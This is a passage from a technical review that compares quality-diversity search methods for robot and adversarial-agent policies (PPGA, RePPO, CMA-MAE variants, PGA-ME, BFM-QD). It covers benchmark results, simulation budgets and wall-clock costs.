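The first sum rewards quality, and the second subtracts a penalty for each pair of policies that behave alike. The length ℓ now sets how close two behaviours must be to count as similar. If two policies with qualities 4 and 9 behave identically, the penalty is √(4 × 9) = 6 and S is 13 − 6 = 7. If their measures are a distance ℓ apart, the penalty falls to 2.2 and S rises to 10.8.

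Hedayatian and colleagues proved that the gradient of S for each policy is an ordinary policy gradient on a modified reward, which is a weighted sum of the task reward and the measure signals. But the exact weight on the task reward can be negative. If a policy with quality 4 behaves the same way as two policies of quality 9, its weight is 1 − ½(1.5 + 1.5) = −0.5, so lowering its task reward raises its modified reward. Training with the exact weights collapsed in every run, so RePPO fixes the task weight at 1.

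The comparison with PPGA covers the same four robots, with five runs per method. Hedayatian and colleagues discarded every policy that scored below 10% of the best one found on the task (25% for the ant). They then multiplied the remaining policies' average score by their Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours. Each cell below gives the best policy's score, followed by this combined score.

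| Robot | PPGA | DCRL-ME | RePPO | Independent PPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,183 / 1,439 | 1,335 / 3,157 | 4,090 / 5,492 | 4,339 / 4,023 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,398 / 8,104 | 7,449 / 24,801 | 9,536 / 26,571 | 10,185 / 9,454 |
| Humanoid | 9,907 / 18,792 | 7,594 / 13,964 | 8,190 / 39,089 | 8,601 / 8,654 |
| Walker | 6,866 / 10,426 | 6,512 / 16,769 | 7,764 / 18,511 | 7,624 / 7,143 |

RePPO had the highest combined score on every robot, although it used fewer time steps than PPGA (2.05 billion versus 2.74 billion). PPGA still found the best humanoid policy, but its lead over DCRL-ME, which the original study had not included, was about 30%. On the ant and the half-cheetah, PPGA's best policy was far worse than ordinary PPO's. This contradicts Batra and colleagues' claim that PPGA matches standard reinforcement learning on all four robots.

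Some of the difference may come from the new setup. Hedayatian and colleagues moved PPGA's code to a newer version of Brax with a different physics backend, kept most of the original settings, and ran it for only 200 rounds. The combined score also suits RePPO, which trains 32 policies to be good and far apart. On the humanoid, PPGA kept 598 policies that passed the quality filter. A tester who wants to know how failures change across a fine grid of speeds and angles may prefer this larger set. Hedayatian and colleagues themselves recommend archives for exhaustive coverage.

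They also found that many archived ant policies stood nearly still and filled different cells by holding different legs off the ground. PPGA's low coverage on the ant is therefore less worrying than it looks, but its low scores there are still a problem.

Like PPGA, RePPO needs suitable per-step signals, and one of its smaller experiments tests a case similar to a crash. In a lunar-landing game, the measures were the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground, so the signal was nonzero at only one step per episode. RePPO's Vendi Score was 2.06, compared with 1.05 for independent PPO runs and 2.05 for the scalable variant of CMA-MAE, a plain emitter. RePPO's policies landed across the width of the screen but varied much less in speed. A single-event signal can therefore produce diversity, but it may not give a tester crashes across a range of impact speeds.

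## The case for plain emitters

Plain emitters use only the objective and measures that the simulator returns at the end of a run, so they don't need a critic, a reward at every time step or extra episodes for estimating gradients. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) argues that this approach can compete with reinforcement learning even when each solution is a neural network with thousands of weights.

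One advantage of plain emitters is that every episode tests a candidate for the archive. By contrast, ME-ES and CMA-MEGA (ES) discard their perturbed copies, and PPGA runs separate episodes to train with PPO. PGA-ME shares the advantage, since it also offers every policy it runs to the archive.

Plain emitters also run faster and are easier to set up. In a trial on four walking robots, with a million evaluations per run, PGA-ME took between 12 and 18 hours, while three plain emitters took between 4 and 8, even though only PGA-ME had a graphics processor, which it used to train its critic. The gap would matter less with a slow simulator, where the episodes take most of the time. Tjanaka and colleagues count 18 settings for PGA-ME and only five for their emitters: the number of emitters, the batch size, the initial step size, the archive's learning rate and the minimum objective. Tuning 18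 settings takes many trial runs, which a comparison at a fixed budget doesn't count.

Finally, plain emitters work with any objective and any measures, even ones like impact speed that are awkward to turn into a per-step signal for PPGA. They can search scenarios as well as agents.

### The quadratic cost of adapting a covariance matrix

The usual objection to plain emitters is that they need too much memory and computation for large policies. For a policy with n parameters, CMA-ES, the optimiser inside CMA-MAE, stores a covariance matrix with n² entries. To draw a candidate, it generates n independent random numbers and multiplies them by the square root of this matrix, which takes n² multiplications. Computing the square root takes about n³ operations, but CMA-ES does this only about once every n candidates, so the average per candidate is also about n².

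| | Scenario with 10 numbers | Policy with 20,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the matrix | 100 | 400 million |
| Memory at 8 bytes per entry | 800 bytes | 3.2 gigabytes |
| Multiplications per candidate | 100 | 400 million |
| Distinct entries to learn | 55 | 200 million |

The last row is about half the first because the matrix is symmetric. With five emitters, each with its own matrix, the policy needs 16 gigabytes for the matrices alone. Time is a bigger problem. On a benchmark with 1,000 parameters, CMA-MAE took 196 minutes on one processor core for two million fast evaluations. A policy with 20 times as many parameters needs about 400 times as much computation per candidate, so one million evaluations would take about 27 days. For the scenario, the computation takes negligible time compared with even a very fast simulator.

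Better hardware could shorten those 27 days considerably, but it wouldn't make the matrix more accurate. A search of 10,000 evaluations provides about 180 for each distinct entry in the scenario's matrix, while a search of a million provides one for every 200 entries in the policy's matrix. The policy search would probably end before its matrix captured much about which weights should change together.

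### Three cheaper versions of CMA-MAE

Tjanaka and colleagues kept the soft archive of CMA-MAE and replaced CMA-ES with optimisers that describe the spread of candidates more simply.

| Method | Description of the spread | Numbers stored for 20,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-MAE | full matrix | 400 million |
| LM-MA-MAE | 40 directions | 800,000 |
| sep-CMA-MAE | one width per weight | 20,000 |
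| OpenAI-MAE | one fixed width for all weights | 1 |

Suppose a crash happens only if the other car drives faster and also brakes later. An emitter with a full covariance matrix can learn to increase speed and braking delay together. sep-CMA-MAE can learn to vary both widely, but only independently, so many of its candidates have a fast car that brakes early. LM-MA-MAE can learn a limited number of such combinations. Its optimiser, LM-MA-ES, comes from *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* (2017), and its computation per candidate grows with n log n rather than n². OpenAI-MAE only moves the centre of the distribution and does not learn its shape.

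Tjanaka and colleagues expected the richer descriptions to produce better archives. They first tested this on problems small enough to use the full matrix, with two million evaluations per run and ten runs per method. In the sphere task, the measures are distorted so that new cells are hard to reach. In the arm task, a robot arm has to reach many points while bending evenly. In the maze task, a small network steers a robot. Each table entry gives the QD score in thousands, followed by the running time in minutes.

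| Method | Sphere, 100 parameters | Sphere, 1,000 | Arm, 1,000 | Maze, 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MAE | 541 / 2.0 | 27 / 196 | 763 / 193 | 663 / 1.1 |
| LM-MA-MAE | 545 / 1.4 | 28 / 13 | 766 / 13 | 640 / 0.7 |
| sep-CMA-MAE | 553 / 1.0 | 28 / 3.9 | 763 / 4.2 | 741 / 0.5 |
| OpenAI-MAE | 7 / 0.7 | 7 / 2.7 | 714 / 3.2 | 751 / 0.4 |

The full matrix was never significantly better than one width per parameter, and on the smaller sphere it was slightly worse. OpenAI-MAE did very badly on both spheres, so being able to adapt the widths matters there. The differences in the maze were not significant.

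These results also show a limit of plain sampling. None of the four methods covered more than 3% of the archive on the 1,000-parameter sphere, whereas CMA-MEGA with exact gradients filled the whole archive on a benchmark of that size. On the 1,000-joint arm, the three adaptive emitters covered about 76%, slightly more than the 74% that CMA-MEGA reached in a separate study. Good gradients therefore help a great deal when new cells are hard to reach, but perhaps not at all when they are easy to reach.

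### Results on walking robots

The main test used four walking robots whose policies had 19,000 to 21,000 weights, again with forward speed as the main objective and foot contact as the measures. Each method ran ten times on each robot, with a million evaluations per run. Because the robots start in random positions, Tjanaka and colleagues reran every archived policy ten times and rebuilt the archives from the average results, which removed most of the lucky results. Each cell gives the QD score in thousands, followed by the score of the best policy.

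| Robot | LM-MA-MAE | sep-CMA-MAE | OpenAI-MAE | PGA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 761 / 2,298 | 730 / 2,199 | 638 / 2,074 | 582 / 2,712 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,830 / 2,244 | 2,892 / 2,318 | 2,675 / 2,172 | 2,682 / 2,722 |
| Hopper | 1,135 / 2,845 | 1,173 / 2,884 | 1,153 / 2,656 | 1,002 / 2,741 |
| Walker | 327 / 1,290 | 325 / 1,258 | 360 / 1,263 | 865 / 2,685 |

LM-MA-MAE and sep-CMA-MAE had significantly higher QD scores than PGA-ME on the ant and the hopper. On the half-cheetah, the differences were not significant. On the two-legged walker, PGA-ME scored more than twice as high as any plain emitter, and its best policy was about twice as good.

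The half-cheetah result slightly overstates how well the plain emitters did. To avoid negative scores, Tjanaka and colleagues added about 2,800 points to every policy's score on this robot, so filling a cell added a lot of points even if the robot barely moved. Without these points, PGA-ME's policies averaged roughly 1,900 and sep-CMA-MAE's roughly 1,700. PGA-ME filled fewer cells, but its robots were faster. It also found the best single policy on every robot except the hopper.

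Nobody has fully explained the loss on the walker. Tjanaka and colleagues point out that only methods with a TD3 critic have done well on it. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't help predict whether a new task will behave like the walker or like the ant. The humanoid also seems hard for plain emitters. In tests by Batra and colleagues, PPGA beat sep-CMA-MAE and other methods on it by a factor of more than four.

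The soft archive explains much of the plain emitters' success. Setting the learning rate α to 1 makes it behave like an ordinary archive. With that setting, the QD score of sep-CMA-MAE fell from 730,000 to 387,000 on the ant and from 1,173,000 to 647,000 on the hopper, both well below PGA-ME's scores. The half-cheetah score did not change. The two versions of CMA-MEGA in the trial used ordinary archives, so their losses to the plain emitters may be due more to the archive than to estimated gradients.

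### Emitters also follow an estimated direction

OpenAI-MAE uses the same estimator as ME-ES and CMA-MEGA (ES), but it estimates the gradient of archive improvement instead of the gradient of the objective. These gradients can point in opposite directions.

The earlier car policy has two weights, θ = (1, 2), and four perturbed copies. Suppose the only measure is the first weight and two archive cells meet at 1. The cell above 1 has a threshold of 5, while the cell below 1 is empty and has a threshold of 0.

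| Perturbation ε | Score | Threshold | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 5.2875 | 5 | 0.2875 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 4.6875 | 0 | 4.6875 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 4.5875 | 0 | 4.5875 |
| (0.5, −1) | 5.3875 | 5 | 0.3875 |

The gradient estimated from the scores was (2.5, −1.25), which raises the first weight. Computed from the improvements, it is (1/0.4) × [−4.4 × (1, 0.5) + 4.2 × (−0.5, 1)] = (−16.25, 5), which lowers the first weight and moves the search into the empty cell. OpenAI-MAE replaces the improvements with their ranks, and the resulting gradient also lowers the first weight.

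Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe CMA-ME as following the natural gradient of archive improvement. In this sense, the CMA-ES emitters also estimate a search direction, and only MAP-Elites does not. CMA-MAE estimates one direction, while CMA-MEGA (ES) estimates one for the objective and one for each measure, then learns how to combine them.

An emitter's search direction is no more accurate than an explicit gradient estimate. An emitter in the walking trial drew 40 candidates at a time, and for 20,000 weights, the cosine between an estimate from 40 candidates and the true direction is below 0.05. But a bad estimate wastes fewer episodes with an emitter, because all 40 episodes test candidates for the archive, whereas CMA-MEGA (ES) uses 100 episodes on perturbed copies that it then discards. OpenAI-MAE is, in effect, an evolution strategy that keeps its perturbed copies, and its results after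 reruns suggest that keeping them is worthwhile even when episodes are noisy.

### Better crossover, and an attempt to choose better parents

Plain variation can also improve without any estimate of a direction. The crossover in PGA-ME and many other methods shifts one parent part of the way towards another. In *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026) added a step that copies stretches of weights unchanged from each parent. In half the offspring, the copying switches between the two parents at random points, on average about every ten weights.

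In 20 runs per robot, with about a million evaluations each, this raised the QD score by 4.6% on the half-cheetah and 11.3% on the walker. The difference on the hopper was not significant. Hutchinson and colleagues did not compare their method with any that uses gradients, but an 11% gain is far too small to close a gap as large as the one between PGA-ME and the plain emitters on the walker. PGA-ME and DCRL-ME also create half of their candidates by crossover, so they might benefit from the same change.

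Calamita and colleagues found that a long line of descent predicts lasting offspring, although their biased choice of parents failed to beat uniform choice. On an ant task with a large archive, when one parent's offspring stayed for 1,000 generations and another's didn't, the first parent had the longer line of descent about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the same archive, strongly favouring parents with high objectives lowered the QD score by 64% and cut coverage from nearly 100% to 52%.

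Hutchinson and colleagues also found that, with the usual crossover, between four and nine directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the policies in a finished archive, even though each policy had about 19,000 weights. The new crossover increased the number of directions to between 16 and 112. A successful archive therefore seems to occupy a tiny part of the space of possible networks, and a search that started in the right part could ignore most of the weights.

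### Searching 50 numbers instead of 20,000

Nazim Bendib, Nicolas Perrin-Gilbert and Olivier Sigaud took this approach in September 2026, in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*. Their method, BFM-QD, first trains a behavioural foundation model, a single network that can act in many ways. The network takes the current state and a list of 50 numbers, z, and changing z changes the behaviour. BFM-QD then freezes the network and searches only over z. The archive stores values of z instead of whole policies, and any emitter can propose new values.

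The objection to a full covariance matrix does not apply when the search is over only 50 numbers. The matrix has 2,500 entries, of which 1,275 are distinct, so a search of 200,000 evaluations provides more than 150 evaluations for each distinct entry.

The model learns from recorded time steps without any reward. In the version that Bendib and colleagues used most, it learns to predict which states each behaviour will visit later, and it learns 50 features φ(s) for each state. Each z defines a reward, φ(s)ᵀz, and the network learns the behaviour that maximises it. Similar values of z therefore tend to produce similar behaviour. Randomly changing z usually produces another sensible movement, whereas the robot usually falls over after a random change to 20,000 weights.

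### The closed-form improvement step

The link between z and rewards also gives BFM-QD a cheap substitute for a policy gradient. If the objective is a sum of rewards r(s), the model can estimate which z stands for the reward most like r. This is ordinary linear regression on states that earlier episodes have visited:

z* = E[ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ φ(s) r(s) ]

BFM-QD then moves a parent from the archive a small distance towards z*, with α = 0.02:

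z′ = (1 − α)z + αz*

Finally, it rescales z′ to a fixed length, which the model requires.

Suppose there are only two features, and the recorded states have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with rewards 2, 1 and 3. The regression gives z* = (2, 1), which fits all three rewards exactly. If lists must have length √2, z* becomes (1.26, 0.63). A parent at (−1, 1) then moves to about (−0.98, 1.02) after rescaling, without a critic or backpropagation.

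Bendib and colleagues show that the step approximates a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the expected reward as well as its slope. But the proof assumes that the features can express the reward and that the expected reward is roughly quadratic around z*. An archive deliberately holds many policies far from z*, where the quadratic assumption may well fail. The step also pulls every policy towards the same point, as the shared critic in PGA-ME does. It preserves diversity only because it is so short, and performance on the walker fell when α exceeded 0.1.

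### Results on 18 tasks

Bendib and colleagues compared BFM-QD with methods that search network weights directly, including CMA-ME and the critic-based DCRL-ME. They ran each method five times per task, with 200,000 evaluations per run.

The methods scored similarly on the eight tasks with a running robot. BFM-QD with a CMA-ME emitter scored between 0.1% and 4% higher than DCRL-ME on the half-cheetah and between 2% and 13% higher on the walker. Ordinary CMA-ME beat this version of BFM-QD on one walker task. With MAP-Elites mutations instead of CMA-ME, BFM-QD scored lower than both DCRL-ME and ordinary CMA-ME on all four half-cheetah tasks, although the paper describes BFM-QD as consistently better than its competitors.

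The other ten tasks gave very different results. In six, an ant moves through a maze, and in four, a robot arm handles a cube. The table shows QD scores. A sparse reward is one that the agent earns only when it succeeds.

| Task | Reward | CMA-ME | DCRL-ME | BFM-QD with CMA-ME | BFM-QD with closed-form step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: save energy | dense | 6 | 61 | 3,657 | 4,074 |
| Ant: reach centre | dense | 0 | 0 | 552 | 163 |
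| Ant: approach top wall | dense | 293 | 153 | 909 | 457 |
| Ant: approach right wall | dense | 175 | 17 | 1,099 | 1,185 |
| Ant: reach top wall | sparse | 0 | 0 | 611 | 70 |
| Ant: reach right wall | sparse | 0 | 0 | 498 | 510 |
| Cube: save energy, sorted by floor position | dense | 4 | 0 | 5,368 | 2,787 |
| Cube: save energy, sorted by height | dense | 2 | 141 | 5,095 | 4,892 |
| Cube: pick and place, sorted by wrist angles | sparse | 443 | 521 | 1,953 | 1,928 |
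| Cube: pick and place, sorted by grasp | sparse | 29 | 6 | 1,073 | 255 |

BFM-QD with CMA-ME beat both ordinary CMA-ME and DCRL-ME by a wide margin on all ten tasks. On the two sparse maze tasks, CMA-ME and DCRL-ME scored zero.

The closed-form step contributed surprisingly little to this. MAP-Elites mutations alone scored 61 on reaching the top wall and 229 on the cube task sorted by grasp. Adding the step raised these scores only to 70 and 255, while switching to CMA-ME raised them to 611 and 1,073. On these tasks, a plain emitter that adapts its search was far more useful than an estimate of the best direction. This makes sense for sparse rewards, since the regression has little signal to fit if few recorded states earned any reward.

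The size of the other gaps is harder to interpret because the competitors had unusual settings. PGA-ME and DCRL-ME trained their critics for 256 steps per 400 evaluations, whereas Faldor and colleagues had used 3,000 steps per 256 evaluations, about 18 times as many per evaluation. PGA-ME also moved each gradient candidate one step instead of 150. The MAP-Elites mutations added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 5 to the network weights, whereas the other studies used 0.02 or less. Better settings could narrow the gaps on the dense tasks, but they would be less likely to help DCRL-ME on the sparse maze tasks, because a critic can't learn from a reward that no policy has earned.

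Bendib and colleagues also tested whether a small search space or pretraining would be enough on its own. One baseline searched a 50-dimensional space learned from the weights of policies in its archive. Another started from a network pretrained on the same recorded data with the task's own reward. On the cube tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, they reached 0.09 and 0.02 respectively, and a combination of the two reached at most 0.15. BFM-QD with plain MAP-Elites mutations reached 0.58, so the benefit seems to come from how the model organises behaviour.

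### Whether pretraining should count as a cost

Collecting the pretraining data took little simulation compared with the search. The maze model learned from 5 million time steps and the cube model from 1 million, while a single search on either task used 200 million. Counting the pretraining data would add 2.5% to the time steps for one maze search and 0.5% for one cube search.

Pretraining took 2.3 hours on a graphics processor. A search then took 1.8 hours with BFM-QD and CMA-ME, compared with 2.3 hours for DCRL-ME, so BFM-QD takes less total time than DCRL-ME from the fifth search in the same simulator onward. Much less pretraining might be enough, since on two tasks most of the gain in QD score came within the first 40,000 of 2 million training steps.

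But these figures leave out the skill that went into the data. The maze and cube recordings come from *OGBench* (2024), a public benchmark for learning from recorded behaviour. Bendib and colleagues describe the maze recordings as the work of random policies, but only the directions were random. The ant had first learned to walk in a separate reinforcement learning run. The benchmark's designers then told it to head in a new random direction every ten steps and added a lot of noise to its actions. For the cube, expert policies picked up and moved blocks, again with added noise. BFM-QD therefore started with examples of walking and grasping, while CMA-ME and DCRL-ME started with random networks. The comparison should include the work of training the walking policy and writing the cube experts, even though the recordings were short.

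Someone testing a new agent may not have any such recordings, and data from earlier failure searches may be a poor substitute. On the walker, a model trained on data from a quality-diversity search scored 5,654, compared with 16,471 for one trained on data from broad exploration. The frozen model also limits what the search can find. If the recordings contain nothing like sudden braking in front of another car, BFM-QD may never find a crash that depends on it.

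Reuse is also harder in testing than in robotics. Each model works for a single environment, and for an adversarial agent, that environment includes the agent being tested. A new version of a driving program may react differently to the same manoeuvre, so the model's predictions could be wrong. The tester might then have to collect new recordings and retrain the model, and that work would benefit only the searches on that version.

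## What each method costs in simulation

A count of evaluations leaves out pretraining and other computation. Papers on quality-diversity search measure computation in four units. An evaluation is one candidate's run in the simulator, which lasts one episode in some studies and ten in others. Time steps measure the amount of simulation. Gradient steps are updates to a network's weights, which take computation but no simulation. Wall-clock time includes everything but depends on the researchers' hardware.

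Time steps and evaluations are easy to confuse, as with the million time steps of Zuo and colleagues and the million evaluations of other studies. The number of time steps per evaluation can also change during a run. An episode ends early when a walking robot falls over, so evaluations use more time steps as the robots improve. In a failure search, the number could fall instead, because a successful adversarial agent uses fewer time steps than an unsuccessful one if a crash ends the episode.

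### The QDGym trial

The fairest common test of these methods is Tjanaka and colleagues' trial on QDGym, a set of walking tasks designed for quality-diversity search. They ran each of five algorithms five times on each of four robots, with one million evaluations per run and one episode per evaluation. The archives had 1,296 cells for the ant and 1,024 for each of the other robots. The table gives the final QD scores in thousands.

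| Algorithm | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA-ME | 1,674 | 4,759 | 2,069 | 1,480 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 1,480 | 4,613 | 1,858 | 1,437 |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 1,650 | 4,489 | 1,017 | 372 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,418 | 4,176 | 1,836 | 448 |
| ME-ES | 540 | 2,297 | 792 | 105 |

The half-cheetah scores include about 2,800 extra points per policy, as in the trial of plain emitters, which adds some 2.9 million points for a full archive. This makes the relative differences between methods look smaller than they are. Without the extra points, PGA-ME's lead over MAP-Elites grows from 14% to about 45%.

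Tjanaka and colleagues hypothesized that CMA-MEGA (ES) and CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) would each beat PGA-ME, ME-ES and MAP-Elites. They also expected CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES), which adds a critic, to beat CMA-MEGA (ES). The next table shows how the first algorithm in each pair compared with the second on QD score. The p-values in brackets are corrected for multiple comparisons, and those below 0.05 count as significant.

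| Comparison | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) against PGA-ME | tie (1) | tie (0.733) | lower (0.003) | lower (<0.001) |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) against MAP-Elites | tie (0.254) | tie (0.215) | lower (0.007) | tie (0.108) |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) against ME-ES | higher (<0.001) | higher (<0.001) | tie (0.841) | higher (<0.001) |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) against PGA-ME | tie (0.093) | tie (1) | tie (0.726) | tie (1) |
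| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) against MAP-Elites | tie (1) | higher (0.010) | tie (1) | higher (<0.001) |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) against ME-ES | higher (<0.001) | higher (<0.001) | higher (<0.001) | higher (<0.001) |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) against CMA-MEGA (ES) | tie (0.250) | tie (0.511) | higher (0.006) | higher (<0.001) |

The first hypothesis failed. CMA-MEGA (ES) did not beat MAP-Elites on any robot and lost to it on the hopper, even though MAP-Elites only adds random noise to old solutions. The second held against ME-ES but not PGA-ME, and it held against MAP-Elites on only two robots. The third held on two robots. Five runs can be too few to detect a sizeable difference. On the ant, CMA-MEGA (ES) scored 16% higher than MAP-Elites on average, but the result counted as a tie.

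Scoring each policy on a single episode favours methods whose policies get lucky. Tjanaka and colleagues reran the archived policies ten times each, and on the hopper the MAP-Elites policies scored on average 509 points lower than the archive had recorded, compared with 187 for CMA-MEGA (ES). Subtracting each method's average drop from all its filled cells leaves MAP-Elites with a QD score of about 1.32 million and CMA-MEGA (ES) with 0.83 million, so luck does not explain CMA-MEGA (ES)'s lower score. The same correction shrinks PGA-ME's lead over CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) on the hopper from 211,000 to about 53,000, which suggests that much of that lead was luck.

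The trial's budget of a million episodes was small for ME-ES. Colas and colleagues had used 10,000 perturbed copies for each gradient, which would have produced only about 100 candidates for an archive of more than 1,000 cells. Tjanaka and colleagues reduced this to 200 evaluations per candidate. For 20,000 weights, that lowers the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients from about 0.45 to 0.07, assuming mirrored pairs. ME-ES therefore had less accurate gradients than its designers intended, and still produced only about five candidates per cell.

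### Why measure gradients did not pay

Tjanaka and colleagues explain that the archives in these tasks were easy to fill and the objective was hard to optimise. Every algorithm except ME-ES filled at least 96% of the cells on every robot, usually within the first 250,000 evaluations. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) used its 500,000 episodes on perturbed copies mainly to estimate measure gradients, which could help it find new cells, but soon there were hardly any left to find.

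The methods also improve their archives differently, as recordings of the archives show. PGA-ME picks parents from all over the archive, so the whole archive improves at once. CMA-MEGA moves a single search policy around and improves the cells near it, a pattern Tjanaka and colleagues compare to brush strokes.

The reward design may also explain the gap between the two versions of CMA-MEGA on the hopper and walker. The tasks include extra rewards, such as one for staying upright, which their designers added to help reinforcement learning. Earlier work found that an evolution strategy could collect this reward by standing still. CMA-MEGA (ES) fits that pattern, since its best hopper policy scored 1,441, compared with 2,598 for the version with a critic. Tjanaka and colleagues suggest that rewards tailored to evolution strategies might change the result, but for now they advise estimating the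 objective's gradient with a critic.

### QD score over the whole run

A final QD score shows nothing about how quickly a method got there. Tjanaka and colleagues therefore also reported the area under the curve of QD score against evaluations. If each round uses λ evaluations, the area is

AUC = Σᵢ λ · (QD score after round i)

Suppose two searches each run ten rounds of 100 evaluations and finish with a QD score of 20. The first reaches 20 in its first round and stays there, so its area is 10 × 100 × 20 = 20,000. The second gains 2 points per round, so its area is 100 × (2 + 4 + … + 20) = 11,000. Dividing each area by the 1,000 evaluations gives the average QD score over the run, which is 20 for the first search and 11 for the second.

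On the hopper, PGA-ME's score averaged 1.81 million over the run, 87% of its final score. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) averaged 1.39 million, 75% of its final score. PGA-ME reached 1.5 million after 100,000 evaluations, while CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) needed 400,000. PGA-ME's average over the run was significantly higher than CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES)'s on the ant (p = 0.020) and the hopper (p = 0.003), although their final scores did not differ significantly on any robot. PGA-ME's average also beat CMA-MEGA (ES)'s on the hopper and walker.

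The area under the curve is a better guide than the final score for a tester who may have to stop early. But it depends on the unit of the horizontal axis. The same run plotted against hours or time steps would have a different area, and a method that computes slowly could lose its lead.

### What a million evaluations bought

The next table shows how much simulation each method needs, calculated from published settings. The first five rows come from the QDGym trial, and the last comes from the settings of Batra and colleagues. All time-step figures assume episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

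| Method | Candidates for the archive | Time steps, at most | Gradient work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | none |
| ME-ES | 5,000 | 1 billion | 5,000 gradients from perturbed copies |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 500,000 | 1 billion | 5,000 gradients for the objective and 5,000 for each measure |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 500,000 | 1 billion | the same number, plus 3 million critic training steps |
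| PGA-ME | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 5 million policy steps, plus 3 million critic training steps |
| PPGA | up to 600,000 | 21 to 27 billion | about 1.3 million PPO updates |

PGA-ME takes 5 million policy steps, moving 50 candidates ten steps each in 10,000 rounds. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) computes only 5,000 gradients of the objective, but each averages over 65,536 recorded time steps, compared with 256 for each of PGA-ME's. In total, PGA-ME processes about 1.3 billion recorded steps this way and CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) about 330 million, a roughly fourfold difference in computation.

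The 5 million steps were also few by later standards. At the settings Faldor and colleagues used, PGA-ME would take about 74 million policy steps and 12 million critic training steps in a run of a million evaluations. Two papers can thus report PGA-ME results at the same number of evaluations but with very different amounts of training. A tester with a slow simulator could benefit from more gradient steps, since they take little time compared with extra episodes. But nobody has shown that more steps always help, and a critic trained for too many steps on too few episodes can overfit to them.

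### Estimating PPGA's total

PPGA appears to need less simulation than PGA-ME when measured in evaluations. Its main runs used fewer than 600,000 evaluations, but each averaged ten episodes, and PPGA also runs separate simulations to train with PPO. Batra and colleagues do not state how many simulations they ran in parallel during training, so the following estimate of simulation per round uses 3,000, the number from the later comparison by Hedayatian and colleagues.

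| Part of the round | Calculation | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the branches | 300 branches × 10 episodes × 1,000 steps | 3.00 million |
| PPO for the gradients | 3,000 simulations × 128 steps × 10 iterations | 3.84 million |
| PPO for walking the search policy | 3,000 simulations × 128 steps × 10 iterations | 3.84 million |
| Total | | 10.68 million |

At 300 branches per round, 600,000 evaluations take 2,000 rounds. Each round uses 10.68 million time steps, so the total is about 21 billion. The true number could be lower because some runs and episodes were shorter.

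The table can be checked against the PPGA runs by Hedayatian and colleagues, which used 2.74 billion time steps over 200 rounds, or 13.7 million per round. That is 3 million more than the table's estimate, exactly the length of 3,000 full episodes. PPGA may use these extra steps to evaluate the search policy itself in every parallel simulation. Including them would raise the estimate for the original runs to about 27 billion steps.

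Either way, an original PPGA run used more than 20 times as many time steps as a PGA-ME run in the QDGym trial, so PPGA's fourfold lead on the humanoid is poor evidence that it makes better use of simulation. The comparison by Hedayatian and colleagues, in which PPGA led DCRL-ME by only about 30%, was more even, with 2.05 billion time steps for PGA-ME and DCRL-ME. It may be unfair to PPGA, which had only about a tenth of its original time steps and could have been far from finished.

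PPGA may also waste some of its simulation. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* that the objective has too much influence on where the search policy moves, and that the policy often gets stuck in one region, where its new branches overlap with old ones and barely improve the archive. They add a bonus to every step of an episode if its measures land in a cell that is still empty. The bonus substantially improved PPGA, and it needs no extra episodes because the measures come from episodes that PPGA already runs. It might also suit adversarial agents, since the bonus can use measures that describe the whole episode, without a step-by-step version.

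### Wall-clock time and the price of a critic

In the paper that introduced CMA-MEGA, Fontaine and Nikolaidis treated evaluating policies as the slow part of PGA-ME and computing gradients as having no effect on its running time. The QDGym trial contradicts this for fast simulators. Tjanaka and colleagues ran every algorithm on 100 processors and added a graphics processor for those with a critic. The table shows average hours per run.

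| Algorithm | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 7.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| MAP-Elites | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| ME-ES | 8.9 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 16.3 | 22.8 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| PGA-ME | 20.0 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

PGA-ME took more than twice as long as MAP-Elites on every robot. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) took about as long as PGA-ME with the same number of critic training steps but far fewer policy steps, so most of PGA-ME's extra time probably went into training the critic.

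Some rankings change when the methods are compared by hours instead of evaluations. On the ant, CMA-MEGA (ES) and PGA-ME tied after a million evaluations, but CMA-MEGA (ES) finished in 7.4 hours, and PGA-ME would have completed only about 370,000 evaluations in that time. On the hopper, PGA-ME does better by either measure. After its first 100,000 evaluations, which took roughly 1.3 hours, it already had a higher QD score than CMA-MEGA (ES) reached in its whole 3.8-hour run.

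### Policy gradients without a critic

If the critic takes most of the time, one remedy is to drop it and keep the policy gradient. Mitsides's *MCPG-ME* describes a method that does this inside the ordinary MAP-Elites loop. The method is called "Monte Carlo" because it uses the rewards that followed an action in a recorded episode instead of a critic's prediction of them.

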